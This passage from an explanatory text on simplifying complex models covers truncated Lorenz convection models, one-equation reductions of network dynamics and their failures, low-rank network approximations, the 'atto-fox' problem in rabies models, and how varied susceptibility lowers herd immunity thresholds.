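The omission also affects solutions that do not run away. At r = 3.5 and σ = 1, both models settle into a steady state, but the heat flux is the same at every height in the seven-mode model and varies with height in the six-mode model. The effect of shear on heat transport is also opposite in the two models. When a shear flow sets in at about r = 8.1 with σ = 7, the heat flux falls in the six-mode model and rises in the seven-mode model.

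The seven-mode model also matched the rate at which the heat flux rose with r in a laboratory experiment. Thiffeault and Horton advise caution about this match because the fluid in the experiment stuck to the floor and ceiling, whereas in the model it slides freely. They also present the seven modes only as an illustration, because such a small model may behave quite differently from the fluid even if it conserves energy. The model's result on shear may be an example, since Olson and Doering (2022) write in *Heat transport in a hierarchy of reduced-order convection models* that shear flow has lowered the average heat transport in simulations of the full equations.

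### Why the right modes keep a model bounded

Lorenz's equations show the argument in its smallest form. Define

Q = X² + Y² + (Z − r − σ)².

Q is never negative, and if any variable grew without limit, Q would too. The three equations give

½ dQ/dt = −σX² − Y² − bZ² + b(r + σ)Z.

In this sum, the XYZ from the heat that the roll carries upward cancels the −XYZ from the loss of contrast. The shift of Z by r + σ removes the remaining terms in XY. Only the last term can be positive, and it grows in proportion to Z, while the negative terms grow as the squares of the variables. Q therefore falls whenever the variables are large enough. Lorenz used this shift to show that his solutions stay bounded.

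Thiffeault and Horton extend the argument to truncations of any size. Their Q is the kinetic energy, plus twice the squares of the temperature modes that vary horizontally, plus the sum of (Tₙ − 2/n)², where Tₙ is the amplitude of temperature mode (0, n). It obeys

dQ/dt ≤ −cQ + 4κN₀.

In this inequality, κ is the thermal conductivity, c is the smaller of κ and twice the viscosity, and N₀ is the number of temperature modes of the form (0, n). When Q exceeds 4κN₀/c, the right-hand side is negative and Q must fall. Every amplitude in the model enters Q as a square, so none can grow without limit.

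The necessary terms cancel only if the model contains the right modes. If N is the largest vertical number in the model, Thiffeault and Horton require every temperature mode from (0, 1) to (0, 2N). The six-mode model has N = 2 but lacks (0, 4), so nothing cancels the heat that roll (1, 2) carries. As with the two patches of land, the remedy is to keep another variable. The limit on Q rises with N₀, so the argument bounds each truncated model but not the fluid itself.

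### Rules for choosing modes

Olson and Doering state two rules for choosing modes:

1. If the model includes both the motion and the temperature of mode (m, n), it must include temperature mode (0, 2n).
2. If it includes the motion of modes (p, q) and (p, s), it must include the motion of both (0, |q − s|) and (0, q + s), or of neither.

The first rule ensures that the model conserves energy. It is looser than Thiffeault and Horton's condition, and the difference matters when two rolls have the same width. For example, the heat that rolls (1, 1) and (1, 3) carry together also changes temperature mode (0, 4), but the first rule alone does not require the model to include that mode. The second rule ensures that total vorticity, the fluid's local rate of spin added up over the whole layer, stays constant when there is no viscosity. The seven-mode model breaks the second rule because it includes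 the motion of (1, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 1) but not of (0, 3). Adding (0, 3) gives an eight-mode model that obeys both rules.

Olson and Doering used the rules to build a series of models with up to 208 modes. They began with Lorenz's three modes and a shear flow, which dies away in a model this small. At each step they added the motion and temperature of the next roll and any (0, n) modes that the roll required. They then asked how much heat each model could carry. The usual measure is the Nusselt number, the total heat flux divided by the flux from conduction alone.

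For Lorenz's equations we can work out the answer by hand. The Nusselt number is 1 + 2Z̄/r, where Z̄ is the average of Z over a long time. Let

V = X²/2σ + (Y² + Z²)/2 − (r − 1)Z.

The equations then give

−dV/dt = (X − Y)² + b(Z − r + 1)² + b(r − 1)(Z − r + 1).

Since V stays bounded, the left-hand side averages to zero over a long time. The two squares cannot be negative, so for r above 1 the average of the last term cannot be positive, and Z̄ is at most r − 1. The Nusselt number is therefore at most 3 − 2/r, for chaotic solutions as well as steady ones. Steady rolls reach this limit. For the larger models, Olson and Doering used a computer to search for functions V that leave a sum of squares in the same way.

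They found that steady rolls also carry the most heat in the larger models, at least for values of r at which the models resemble the fluid. These rolls appear first as the heating increases, and they involve no shear flow. In models with up to ten modes, they carry exactly as much heat as in Lorenz's model. The 14-mode model is the first in which they carry more, because it is the first to include mode (1, 3), whose omission from Lorenz's model has the effect we estimated above. Lorenz's three modes excite the temperature of mode (1, 3), which in turn excites the motion of that mode and the temperature modes (0, 4) and (0, 6). Together these increase the heat flux.

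Even a model that obeys both rules fails to reproduce how the Nusselt number grows as heating increases. In Lorenz's model, the number never exceeds 3, however strong the heating. The computed limits on the 10-mode and 18-mode models level off at 5 and 7, and each further temperature mode of the form (0, 2n) raises the limit by about 2. Real convection shows no such ceiling. Recent experiments and simulations suggest that the Nusselt number grows roughly as the cube root of the Rayleigh number for Rayleigh numbers from about 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵.

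Adding modes widens the range in which the models can be trusted, but slowly. At r = 5, the highest temperatures in models with between 8 and 32 modes already occur inside the fluid, which would not happen under the full equations. For r up to about 30, the limits on heat transport stop changing as modes are added only once a model has around 154 of them. Lorenz's three equations at r = 28 are therefore far outside the range in which they describe convection.

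### Chaos and the weather

Adding modes also affects the chaos. In 1984 James Curry and colleagues found that chaos in truncated models of two-dimensional convection disappears when the resolution is high enough. In the meteorologist Bo-Wen Shen's extended Lorenz models, adding modes shifts the level of heating at which chaos begins. Lorenz's equations do have an irregular solution at r = 28, but this is not evidence that a two-dimensional layer of fluid behaves irregularly under the same heating.

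Lorenz's conclusion about weather forecasting does not depend on the convection model. He had reached it two years before he saw Saltzman's solution, as Lewis and Lakshmivarahan recount. In 1959 he was running a weather model with 12 variables and restarted it from numbers the computer had printed earlier, rounded to three decimal places. The rounding errors grew until, after about two months of simulated weather, the new run no longer resembled the old one. Nobody measures the atmosphere that accurately, so he concluded that long-range forecasts would fail. He looked for a simpler model because he wanted a more convincing example of the effect.

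The 1963 paper also gives a general argument for systems with any finite number of variables. A system that stays within bounds must eventually come very close to a state it has been in before. If its path is stable, meaning that nearby states stay close together, its future from the second visit will closely follow its future from the first, and it will nearly repeat itself from then on. A bounded system that never settles into such repetition must therefore be unstable, and small errors in measuring its state will eventually grow large. Lorenz allowed for a theoretical exception, a path whose stability fades with time, which would make long-range prediction of the atmosphere harder the longer forecasters waited, but he thought it uncharacteristic of real fluids.

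This argument holds only if solutions stay bounded, as they always do in an energy-conserving truncation but not always in the six-mode model. It also requires that the weather not repeat itself, which is checked by observation. Neither condition depends on whether three modes describe convection well.

When Lorenz described his 12-variable result at a conference in Tokyo in 1960, the meteorologist Jule Charney asked how predictability would depend on the number of variables. The general argument doesn't settle this, because it shows that errors must eventually grow but not how soon forecasts fail.

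## Networks: thousands of equations reduced to one

A truncated model of convection can need more than a hundred modes to be reliable. In 2016 Jianxi Gao, Baruch Barzel and Albert-László Barabási proposed a much more drastic reduction for networks, in which many nodes influence one another through links. The nodes might be species that help each other survive, genes that switch each other on, or people who can infect each other. A model of such a network normally has one equation per node. Gao, Barzel and Barabási replaced these with a single equation and used it to predict when a network would collapse, for example when an ecosystem would lose most of its species.

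### What the single equation averages

Each node i has an activity xᵢ, such as the abundance of a species, which changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = F(xᵢ) + Σⱼ AᵢⱼG(xᵢ, xⱼ).

F is what the node would do on its own, G is the effect of a neighbour j, and Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link from j to i, or zero if there is no link. The reduction keeps only an average of the activities, in which each node counts in proportion to its degree, the number of its links. Well-connected nodes count for more because they affect more of the network. If x now stands for this average, the reduced model is

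dx/dt = F(x) + βG(x, x),

which describes one imaginary node that interacts with itself. When all links have strength 1 and work in both directions, the effective coupling β is the mean of the squared degrees divided by the mean degree. This equals the mean degree plus the variance of the degrees divided by their mean, so β is large if the network is dense or if a few nodes have most of the links.

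*Accuracy of a one-dimensional reduction of dynamical systems on networks* (Kundu, Kori and Masuda, 2022) identifies four approximations behind this equation. One treats every node's neighbours as a sample of the whole network in which nodes appear in proportion to their degree. This requires the degrees of linked nodes to be uncorrelated. The other three each replace the average of a function with the function of an average, which was also the error in using the mean of the two patches.

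If the approximations hold, the shape of a network matters only through β. *Network resilience* (2020), a review of the field, describes the patterns of resilience as dependent on the system's own dynamics and independent of the network's layout. For example, a common model of gene activity reduces to

dx/dt = −x + βx²/(1 + x²).

The inactive state x = 0 is always steady. Any active steady state must satisfy x² − βx + 1 = 0, which has real solutions only if β is at least 2. As a network loses genes, β falls and the active state weakens. At β = 2 the active state disappears, and activity drops from 1 to zero. The same curve of active state against β should hold for every network of this kind. For example, a network in which every gene has five links has β = 5, and so does one in which a fifth of the genes have eight links and the rest have two. The theory predicts the same average activity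 for both. Li, Wu and Tu (2026), in *Compressing Complexity*, a review of methods for reducing networks, call this universality the most significant theoretical implication of the framework.

### An epidemic that five equations rule out

A star of one hub and four leaves is small enough to check by hand. Suppose an infection spreads along its links at rate λ and infected nodes recover at rate 1. Each node's activity is its probability of being infected, which changes at the rate

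dxᵢ/dt = λ(1 − xᵢ) × (sum of xⱼ over its neighbours) − xᵢ.

These five equations already simplify the chance events of an infection, but they serve here as the full system.

The degrees are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Their mean is 1.6 and the mean of their squares is 4, so β = 4/1.6 = 2.5. The single equation is dx/dt = 2.5λ(1 − x)x − x, which predicts a lasting outbreak if λ exceeds 1/2.5 = 0.4. At λ = 0.45, it predicts that x will settle at about 11 per cent.

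Now let h be the hub's probability and l the probability of each leaf, if all leaves start alike. Adding the hub's equation to twice a leaf's gives

d(h + 2l)/dt = (2λ − 1)(h + 2l) − 6λhl.

If λ is below 0.5, the right-hand side is negative whenever any node has a chance of being infected, so the infection dies out. The true threshold is therefore 0.5, and at 0.45 the reduced model predicts an epidemic that the node equations rule out. The 2 in the formula is the star's largest eigenvalue. When the hub's value h is twice each leaf's value l, the values of each node's neighbours add up to twice the node's own value, since 4l = 2h for the hub and h = 2l for each leaf. Such a set of values is an eigenvector of the network, and the multiple is its eigenvalue.

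The reduction fails because a leaf's only neighbour is the hub and the hub's neighbours are all leaves, so neither's neighbours are representative of the network. No other equation for the same average would work, because the average alone does not determine how it will change. At λ = 0.45, if every node starts with a 1 per cent chance of infection, the degree-weighted average is 1 per cent and at first rises. If the hub instead starts at 1.33 per cent and the leaves at 0.67 per cent, the average is also 1 per cent but falls from the start.

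In an epidemic, this error raises a false alarm and wastes effort, but in another system it gives false reassurance. Suppose the five nodes are genes that obey the activity model. Since β is 2.5, the single equation predicts a stable active state with x = 2. In the full equations, a steady state needs h = 4l²/(1 + l²) and l = h²/(1 + h²). For any positive number z, z²/(1 + z²) is at most z/2, with equality only at z = 1. An active state would therefore need h to be at most 2l and l to be at most h/2, so h would have to equal 2l. That requires equality in both bounds, which happens only when h and l are both 1, and then h is not 2l. The star therefore has no active state, and its genes all switch off.

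### Tests on larger networks

Kundu and colleagues chose networks without degree correlation, so that any error would come from the other three approximations. They used two networks of 500 nodes. In one, every node had eight links. The other was scale-free, with an average of about eight links per node but a few nodes that had very many. They removed nodes in random order and compared the single equation with the full equations for five kinds of dynamics.

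For the infection, the single equation located the threshold accurately on both networks. Near the threshold almost nobody is infected, so the factor 1 − xᵢ is close to 1 for every node and averaging it introduces little error. The equation did worse for two models with abrupt transitions: an ecosystem of species that help each other, and a network of nodes that each have two stable states. In both, the error was small over most of the range, but the equation misplaced the tipping point, which Gao, Barzel and Barabási had most wanted to predict. The ecosystem's tipping point was further off on the scale-free network.

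In most cases, the error grew with the spread of the nodes' activities relative to their mean. It did not depend on whether well-connected nodes were more active, as they nearly always were. Kundu and colleagues also note that the method cannot handle diffusion, where a node gains in proportion to the difference xⱼ − xᵢ. The difference between the imaginary node and itself is zero, so the interaction disappears from the equation. If animals could migrate between the two patches in this way, the single equation would be the same with or without migration.

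Gao, Barzel and Barabási had stated conditions for their method: little degree correlation, similar activity at every node, and interactions that are all positive. Tu, Grilli and colleagues (2017), in *Collapse of Resilience Patterns in Generalized Lotka-Volterra Dynamics and Beyond*, showed that these are neither sufficient nor necessary. They studied a standard model of S interacting species, with interaction strengths drawn at random from a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If all the strengths are independent, the typical error of the reduction is about

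σ²/(μ²S^(3/2)).

With 50 species, this is 0.3 per cent if σ equals μ and 28 per cent if σ is ten times μ. The reduction can therefore work when some interactions are helpful and others harmful, provided their mean is not close to zero. It can fail when all the interactions are helpful but their strengths are very unequal.

Tu and colleagues also found that the single equation can have a stable state when the full system has none. For example, suppose two competing species each grow at the rate x(1 − x − 2y), where x is the species' own abundance and y is its competitor's. The reduced model is dx/dt = x − 3x², which settles at 1/3, so a manager relying on it would expect the species to coexist. The full equations also have a steady state with both species at 1/3, but if one becomes even slightly more abundant than the other, the gap grows until the less abundant species dies out. The survivor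 then reaches 1, and the average is 1/2.

### When one equation is not enough

In *Spectral dimension reduction of complex dynamical networks*, Laurence, Doyon and colleagues (2018) asked which weighted average comes closest to obeying an equation of its own. They found that the weights must form an eigenvector of the network, and they chose the one with the largest eigenvalue. In the star, the hub then counts twice as much as a leaf, rather than four times as much as in Gao, Barzel and Barabási's average, and the threshold moves to the correct 0.5. The predicted levels of infection also improve. At λ = 1, the degree-weighted equation predicts an average of 0.60, and the true value is 0.49. The equation of Laurence and colleagues predicts 0.40 for their average, and the true value is 0.45.

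Degree is a good substitute for these weights in random networks without correlations, if

⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ > √k_max × ln N,

where the left-hand side is the effective coupling, k_max is the largest degree and N is the number of nodes. The star fails this test, since 2.5 is less than 2 × ln 5, or 3.2.

Laurence and colleagues found that link density affects accuracy much more than the number of nodes does. They compared two random networks of 200 nodes, one in which each pair of nodes had a 10 per cent chance of a link and one in which the chance was 50 per cent. They weakened the links of the denser network to give both the same largest eigenvalue. The total link strength per node then had a variance of about 2 in the denser network and 18 in the sparser one. The nodes of a dense network therefore behave more alike, and one number describes them better.

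If several eigenvalues are about equally large, the model needs several averages. This always happens in bipartite networks, which have two groups of nodes and links only between the groups, such as plants and their pollinators, because their eigenvalues come in pairs of equal size and opposite sign. This explains why Jiang and colleagues, who studied 59 such ecosystems, got better predictions from two equations than from one. The star is also bipartite, and two equations, one for the hub and one for the leaves, reproduce it exactly because the leaves are interchangeable, like the molecules in the Ehrenfest model. Li and colleagues warn that such exact reductions are fragile, because a single misplaced link can break the symmetry. For example, linking two of the leaves would split the leaves into two groups and make a third equation necessary.

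A single average can also fail when a network is made of separate communities. Laurence and colleagues studied two communities of 100 nodes, linking 40 per cent of pairs within one, 70 per cent within the other, and only 0.3 per cent of pairs between them. The leading eigenvector gives nodes in the sparser community about a hundredth of the weight of those in the denser one, so the average barely reflects half the network. Adding the second eigenvector corrects this, and the model then predicts that the communities become active at different points. Li and colleagues describe networks in which some communities collapse while others survive, a state that one average cannot represent, whatever its weights.

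### The low-rank hypothesis

Counting large eigenvalues works less well for networks in which links have directions or mixed signs, because the eigenvalues may be complex numbers. Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2022), in *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems*, used singular value decomposition, which applies to any matrix. It writes the table of link strengths W as a sum of simple patterns:

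W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern takes a sum of all the nodes' activities, weighted by v, multiplies it by σ, and distributes the result using the weights in u. The strengths σ are the singular values, which are never negative and appear in decreasing order. The rank of W is the number of nonzero singular values. The star has rank 2, with one pattern for the hub's effect on the leaves and another for the leaves' effect on the hub, both with a singular value of 2. The sum of the first n patterns is provably the best possible approximation of W by a matrix of rank n.

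The low-rank hypothesis is the assumption that the singular values fall quickly, so that a few patterns nearly reproduce the network. Thibeault and colleagues argue that many modellers had relied on it without saying so. They tested it on 679 real networks, 502 unweighted and 177 weighted, which included wiring diagrams of brains, food webs and social networks. The rank itself was often close to the number of nodes, but most of the singular values were small. The authors therefore used measures that give little weight to small values. One is the stable rank,

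(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/σ₁²,

which was generally below 10 per cent of the number of nodes.

A low stable rank is weaker evidence than it looks. Imagine a network of 1,000 nodes with one singular value of 10 and 999 of 1. Its stable rank is about 11, but the first 11 patterns contain only 10 per cent of the sum of squares, and each of the other 989 is as strong as the second. In the real networks, the singular values kept falling instead of levelling off like this. The other measures that Thibeault and colleagues tried gave similar results, though their values were usually higher than the stable rank.

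### How far the reduced equations can be wrong

A good approximation of the links doesn't guarantee a good approximation of the behaviour. To connect them, Thibeault and colleagues measure how far a reduction is from closure. Let f(x) now be the rate at which the full state x changes, M the table of weights that turns N activities into n averages, and F the rate of change in the reduced model. The alignment error is

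ℰ(x) = ‖M f(x) − F(Mx)‖/√n,

where the bars denote the length of a vector. It compares the true rates of change of the averages with the rates that the reduced model gives them.

For M they use the sending weights v of the first n patterns. For F they expand the n averages into a full state of N activities, apply the original equations to it, and average the result. They prove that the error then satisfies

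√n ℰ(x) ≤ (error from the nodes' own dynamics) + σₙ₊₁ × (sensitivity to input) × ‖x‖.

The last term contains σₙ₊₁, the strength of the strongest pattern that the model omits, so it shrinks quickly if the singular values do. The other term comes from applying each node's own dynamics to the part of the state that the averages leave out. This term is zero if every node's dynamics are linear with the same rate. The reduction is then exact once n reaches the rank of W, as it is for a large class of artificial neural networks. But if the nodes' dynamics are nonlinear, the term can remain large however simple the links are. The two patches of land had no links, so every singular value was zero, yet their mean still gave a wrong forecast.

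The bound also concerns the rates of change at one moment, and small errors in these can add up or shift a threshold. Thibeault and colleagues therefore compared the long-run behaviour of full and reduced models in four cases:

| Dynamics | Network | Nodes | Result of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | Contacts in a high school | 327 | Finds the threshold; more equations improve predictions above it |
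| Firing of neurons | Nervous system of a roundworm | 297 | Reproduces a state that depends on the network's history |
| Growth of microbes | Human gut | 838 | Reproduces stable branches; the error falls more slowly than the singular values |
| Artificial neural network | Trained connections | 669 | Approaches the true repeating cycle, and is exact at full rank |

The last case doesn't show that trained networks have low rank in general, because the researchers had first shrunk the trained network's singular values to make the exact result stand out. For the gut, the final state depended on the starting state, and they compared averages over many starting states. A modeller must still decide how many equations to keep, which depends on whether the aim is, for example, to find out if a threshold exists or to locate it accurately.

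The authors warn that the effective ranks of real networks are often a non-negligible fraction of the number of nodes, so anyone who unknowingly assumes low rank may oversimplify the system. If the effective rank is a tenth of the number of nodes, a network of 20,000 nodes still needs 2,000 equations. Gao, in *Intrinsic simplicity of complex systems* (2024), a commentary on this work, accepts that his own method, which reduces the system to one equation, is the extreme case and preserves less of the behaviour. He considers the best number of dimensions an open problem and suggests asking whether large language models also have low rank. He also objects that singular vectors are harder to interpret than degree. Each of the new averages generally involves most of the network, so a biologist cannot easily say what it measures.

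### Interactions that the reduction creates

The overlap between these averages also means that the effect of one average on another can depend on a third, even though nodes in the infection model affect one another only in pairs. The reduced equations can therefore mislead anyone who reads them as a description of the parts.

Three people are enough to show why. Suppose persons 1 and 2 can infect each other at rate γ and recover at rate 1, while person 3 has no contact with either. Instead of following each person, a modeller follows three overlapping sums,

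S = x₁ + x₂, T = x₂ + x₃ and U = x₁ + x₃.

The number of new infections depends on the product x₁x₂. Written in the new variables, x₁ is (S + U − T)/2 and x₂ is (S + T − U)/2, so

dS/dt = (γ − 1)S + (γ/2)[(T − U)² − S²].

Expanding the square gives a term −γTU, so T's effect on S depends on U. The three people have only one link between them, so this three-way interaction comes entirely from the choice of variables. If each average covered a separate group of people, the infection model would have only pairwise interactions between the groups. Thibeault and colleagues prove that polynomial equations of degree d can produce interactions among up to d + 1 averages. The infection equations have degree 2, so they can produce interactions among up to three. The researchers add that using separate groups does not always prevent interactions among more than two averages, because a node may also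 respond nonlinearly to its total input.

They conclude that many reported interactions among three or more units may be by-products of a coarse description. An electrode in the brain, for example, picks up the summed activity of many neurons, and nearby electrodes pick up overlapping sums. A three-way interaction among their signals therefore does not establish that neurons interact in threes. The authors urge experimenters to measure the same system at several scales, which would help distinguish these by-products from real interactions among the units.

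The distinction matters because some systems do have three-way interactions between their parts, and these can change the way a system tips. Suppose people also catch an infection, or a rumour, when two members of their group have it at once. A single equation for this is

dx/dt = −x + a(1 − x)x + b(1 − x)x²,

where a is the strength of pairwise spread and b that of spread by threes. Without b, an outbreak needs a to exceed 1. With a = 0.5 and b = 3, an outbreak that starts below one third of the population dies out, but one that starts above a third grows or shrinks to one half and stays there. A model with only pairwise terms would miss this second stable state. *Resilience Beyond Pairwise Networks* (2026) notes that earlier single-equation models captured such abrupt transitions, but that existing methods generally treat one order of interaction at a time. When a network has both pairs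 and triangles, it argues, adding another coupling term to the equation is not enough.

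## Epidemics: treating individuals as averages

The infection equations for networks gave every node its own probability of infection. Most epidemic models instead sort a population into a few classes, such as susceptible and infected, and track only the size of each class. They treat that size as a continuous quantity, although animals and people come in whole numbers, and they assume that the members of a class are alike and mix evenly. Rabies in foxes is the best-known example of how the first simplification can fail, and COVID-19 tested the second.

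### Rabies and the atto-fox

In the twentieth century rabies spread through the foxes of continental Europe, and outbreaks tended to return every three to five years. *Atto-Foxes and Other Minutiae* (Fowler, 2021) traces the models developed to explain this pattern. In 1981 Roy Anderson and colleagues showed that a few equations could produce recurring outbreaks. In 1986 Murray, Stanley and Brown added the wandering of rabid foxes to the model, so that it also described how the disease spreads across a landscape.

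Cruickshank, Gurney and Veitch (1999), in *The Characteristics of Epidemics and Invasions with Thresholds*, give a version with three densities, each in foxes per square kilometre. S is the density of susceptible foxes, E of those incubating the virus, and I of rabid ones:

dS/dt = qS(1 − S/K) − βSI

dE/dt = βSI − (a + d)E

dI/dt = aE − cI + D ∂²I/∂x².

Healthy foxes multiply at up to q = 0.5 per year until they reach the carrying capacity K, which ranges from 0.2 to 4. Incubation lasts about a month (a = 13 per year), a few foxes die of other causes in that time (d = 0.5), and a rabid fox lives about five days (c = 73). β = 80 sets how easily rabies passes between foxes, and D sets how far rabid foxes wander. With these values, rabies can spread only where the density of susceptible foxes exceeds about 0.95 per square kilometre.

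In the model, rabies introduced at one place spreads outward in a wave at a steady speed. About five smaller waves follow, and the disease then settles at a constant level.

Denis Mollison objected to the later waves in *Dependence of epidemic and population velocities on basic parameters* (1991). Between the first and second waves, the density of infected foxes in the model falls to about 10⁻¹⁸ per square kilometre, or one "atto-fox", where the epidemic began. At that density, all the land on Earth would hold less than a billionth of an infected fox. Mollison wrote that "the model then allows this atto-fox to start the second wave". *Effect of population size in a Prey-Predator model* (Campillo and Lobry, 2011) quotes the passage in full. In the full system, the number of infected foxes in an area is a whole number, and once it reaches zero it stays there until an infected animal arrives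 from elsewhere. The continuous equations don't follow this rule because their densities can shrink forever without reaching zero.

Fowler attributes the tiny densities to the difference between two timescales. In a year without new infections, the number of foxes incubating rabies would fall by a factor of about 700,000, while the healthy population can grow by at most 65 per cent. Where K is 4, the first wave kills about 98 per cent of the foxes, and the survivors need about six years to recover enough for rabies to spread again. If we ignore movement between areas, the infected density drops below one atto-fox in that time.

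### The predictions that survive

To find out which predictions depend on fractions of a fox, Cruickshank and colleagues reduced transmission at low densities of rabid foxes, so that rabies could not grow below a threshold density. They estimated the threshold from the movements of rabid foxes. A rabid fox is unlikely to live longer than ten days, and typically ends up 3 to 6 kilometres from where it started. A healthy fox with no rabid fox within three times that distance is probably safe. This puts the threshold between 0.001 and 0.0045 rabid foxes per square kilometre, at least a million billion times the density that started Mollison's second wave.

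With this change, the later waves disappear. Rabies dies out behind the front and the foxes return to their carrying capacity. Gurney and Nisbet had already found in 1998 that a threshold of one rabid fox per million square kilometres is enough to do this.

The first wave changes much less. A threshold of 0.002 slows it by about 30 per cent if everything else stays the same. But modellers had chosen β so that rabies died out below the same fox density in the model as in the field, and adding a threshold raises that density in the model. When Cruickshank and colleagues re-estimated β to match the field data, the speed returned to nearly its original value. The remaining difference was much smaller than the uncertainty about how far rabid foxes wander. Mollison also defends using simple models to estimate wave speed, since they generally give the same speed as more complicated ones.

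However, rabies outbreaks do recur, so removing the model's false waves leaves the real ones unexplained. Fowler suggests that the virus survives in a reservoir. Experiments in the 1960s indicated that about 10 per cent of infected foxes live for up to six months. Fox populations take years to regrow, so these animals would have to pass the virus on slowly at low density. Fowler notes that other mammals also carry rabies. A disease can also return from neighbouring areas, as measles did from London to smaller British towns before vaccination. The original model therefore reproduced a real pattern by an impossible mechanism, and a modeller who checked only whether outbreaks recurred would not have noticed.

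Modellers still have to guard against this error. *When vector abundance constrains vector-borne transmission* (2026) considers diseases carried by insects whose numbers fall in some seasons. In the continuous equations, a tiny remnant of infection survives until the insects return and then starts a new outbreak. The paper's correction reduces transmission to the insects when the model has less than one infectious host in the whole area. At a tenth of a host, transmission is a tenth of what the usual equation would give.

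### How large a population has to be

Even a fairly small population can behave as continuous equations predict if it stays near a steady size. Fowler analyses a population in which each individual has a constant birth rate and a death rate that rises with crowding, so that births and deaths balance at a size K. Chance eventually wipes out any such population, but his formula gives an average time to extinction of about 38 lifetimes if K is 5, 2,500 if K is 10, and 26 million if K is 20.

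Populations that oscillate can need to be far larger before averages describe them reliably. Campillo and Lobry simulated predators and prey, with ω animals for each unit of prey density. The continuous equations for this system predict a steady cycle in which the prey stay far from zero. When ω was 4 million, the populations died out within 1,000 units of time in all 1,000 simulations. They died out in about half the simulations when ω was 13 million, and in none when it was 20 million.

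This happens because the cycle passes very close to another path, along which the prey almost vanish before they recover. Random births and deaths can push the system from the cycle onto that path. A smaller population has larger random fluctuations relative to its size, and its last remaining animal represents a higher density, so the risk of extinction rises steeply as ω falls. Campillo and Lobry concede that their example requires a finely tuned death rate for the predators. But if the death rate varied with the seasons, it would pass through the dangerous range repeatedly. In their simulation of that case, the populations died out when ω was 10 million.

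Whether a model can use averages therefore depends on the smallest size a population reaches, which may be far below its usual size. In an epidemic, the relevant population is the infectious individuals. In *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology*, Proverbio, Katz and Giordano (2025) use continuous equations only when the number of infectious individuals is sufficiently large, which rules out a city of millions with three cases.

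### When whole individuals save a population

Continuous equations can also make the opposite error, predicting extinction when discrete individuals survive. Shnerb, Louzoun and colleagues (2000) studied a model where this happens in *The importance of being discrete*. Two kinds of particle wander over a grid. Type A particles never die, while type B particles die at rate μ and multiply at rate λ for each A at the same site. We can think of A as food that never runs out and B as the animals that eat it.

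If a and b are the average numbers of A and B per site, the continuous equations reduce to

db/dt = (λa − μ)b.

When λa is less than μ, the B population should shrink exponentially. But A particles come in whole numbers, so even when they are scattered at random, some sites have several and many have none. As *Spatial Patterns in Chemically and Biologically Reacting Flows* explains, the Bs die in most places but survive close to the A particles, which are their food. Their offspring are born nearby, where food is also more plentiful than average.

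A simplified case shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose nothing moves, there is on average one A per site, λ is 0.5 and μ is 1. Births exceed deaths only at sites with three or more As, which make up 8 per cent of the grid. If the Bs start evenly spread, their expected total falls to 68 per cent of its original value and then rises. By time 4 it is 11 times the original value, whereas the continuous equation predicts 14 per cent. The true average growth is

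(λa − μ)b + λ × (covariance of A and B),

where the covariance is positive if Bs are more common at sites with more As. The mean of the two patches failed for a similar reason, but there the omitted term reduced growth, and here it increases it.

In the actual model both types move, so clusters of food break up. *How do life, economy and other complex systems escape the heat death?* (2014) describes how the Bs still form islands that grow by exploiting chance concentrations of A. *The importance of being discrete* reports that the Bs always survive in two dimensions.

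*Unbounded autocatalytic growth on diffusive substrate* reported later simulations in one dimension, in which growth was almost certain under some conditions, extinction was almost certain under others, and the outcome was uncertain in between. The simulations counted a population as growing once it reached 10⁵⁰ particles, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. The model shows that a forecast of extinction based on average conditions can be wrong, but real populations may not escape extinction this way, because nothing in the model limits crowding or uses up the food.

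### The herd immunity threshold

Even when there are enough people to use continuous equations, assuming everyone is alike can cause errors. American Scientist's *Approximating Reality* (2023) compares epidemic models to equations for a fluid, with much of what is unknown about a disease combined into one reproduction number, R₀. R₀ is how many people one infected person infects on average when nobody is immune.

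If people mix evenly and a fraction p of them are immune, each infected person infects R₀(1 − p) others. An epidemic shrinks when this is less than 1, which requires p to exceed

1 − 1/R₀.

This is the herd immunity threshold. For R₀ = 2.5, a common estimate for the original strain of the COVID-19 virus, it is 60 per cent. An epidemic continues past the threshold because many people are infectious when it is reached. If nobody changed their behaviour, an epidemic with R₀ = 2.5 would infect about 89 per cent of an evenly mixed population.

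### When people differ

Some people are more likely to catch a disease than others, because of their biology or because they meet more people. These people tend to be infected early. Those who remain are less likely to catch it, so the epidemic starts to shrink sooner than the formula predicts.

To calculate by how much, let x be a person's susceptibility relative to the average. Someone with susceptibility x is still uninfected with probability exp(−xθ), where θ measures the total exposure so far. Suppose x follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. Its spread is given by the coefficient of variation CV, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If a fraction S of the population is still susceptible, the average susceptibility within that group has fallen to S raised to the power CV². Each infected person therefore infects

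R₀ × S × S^(CV²) = R₀S^(1 + CV²)

others. Setting this equal to 1 gives the new threshold:

1 − (1/R₀)^(1/(1 + CV²)).

Infection removes the most susceptible people fastest, but if susceptibility initially follows a gamma distribution, it still does among those who remain, with the same CV. For the patches, keeping the variance required keeping further quantities too. Here the reduced model is closed, because S is the only quantity we need to track if we know CV.

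For R₀ = 2.5, the results are:

| Coefficient of variation | Herd immunity threshold | Total infected if behaviour never changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (everyone alike) | 60% | 89% |
| 1 | 37% | 60% |
| 2 | 17% | 29% |

The most susceptible fifth of the population accounts for about half of all susceptibility when CV is 1, and about 80 per cent when CV is 2. The effect is greater still if people differ in their number of contacts, because the people most likely to catch the virus are then also the most likely to pass it on. The factor 1 + CV² becomes 1 + 2CV², which lowers the threshold to 26 per cent when CV is 1 and 10 per cent when CV is 2.

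These lower thresholds apply only to immunity acquired through infection. Vaccinating people at random does not select the most susceptible, so it still has to immunise 60 per cent of the population.

In 2020, Tom Britton, Frank Ball and Pieter Trapman published a moderate estimate from a model in which half of the population has a standard level of social activity, a quarter has half that level, and a quarter has double. If R₀ is 2.5, the epidemic starts to shrink when it has infected 46 per cent of the population, including about 26 per cent of the least active group, 45 per cent of the middle group and 70 per cent of the most active. When they added age groups that mix unevenly, the threshold fell to 43 per cent. They offered this as an illustration of the effect, not a best estimate, because they had chosen the activity levels for simplicity.

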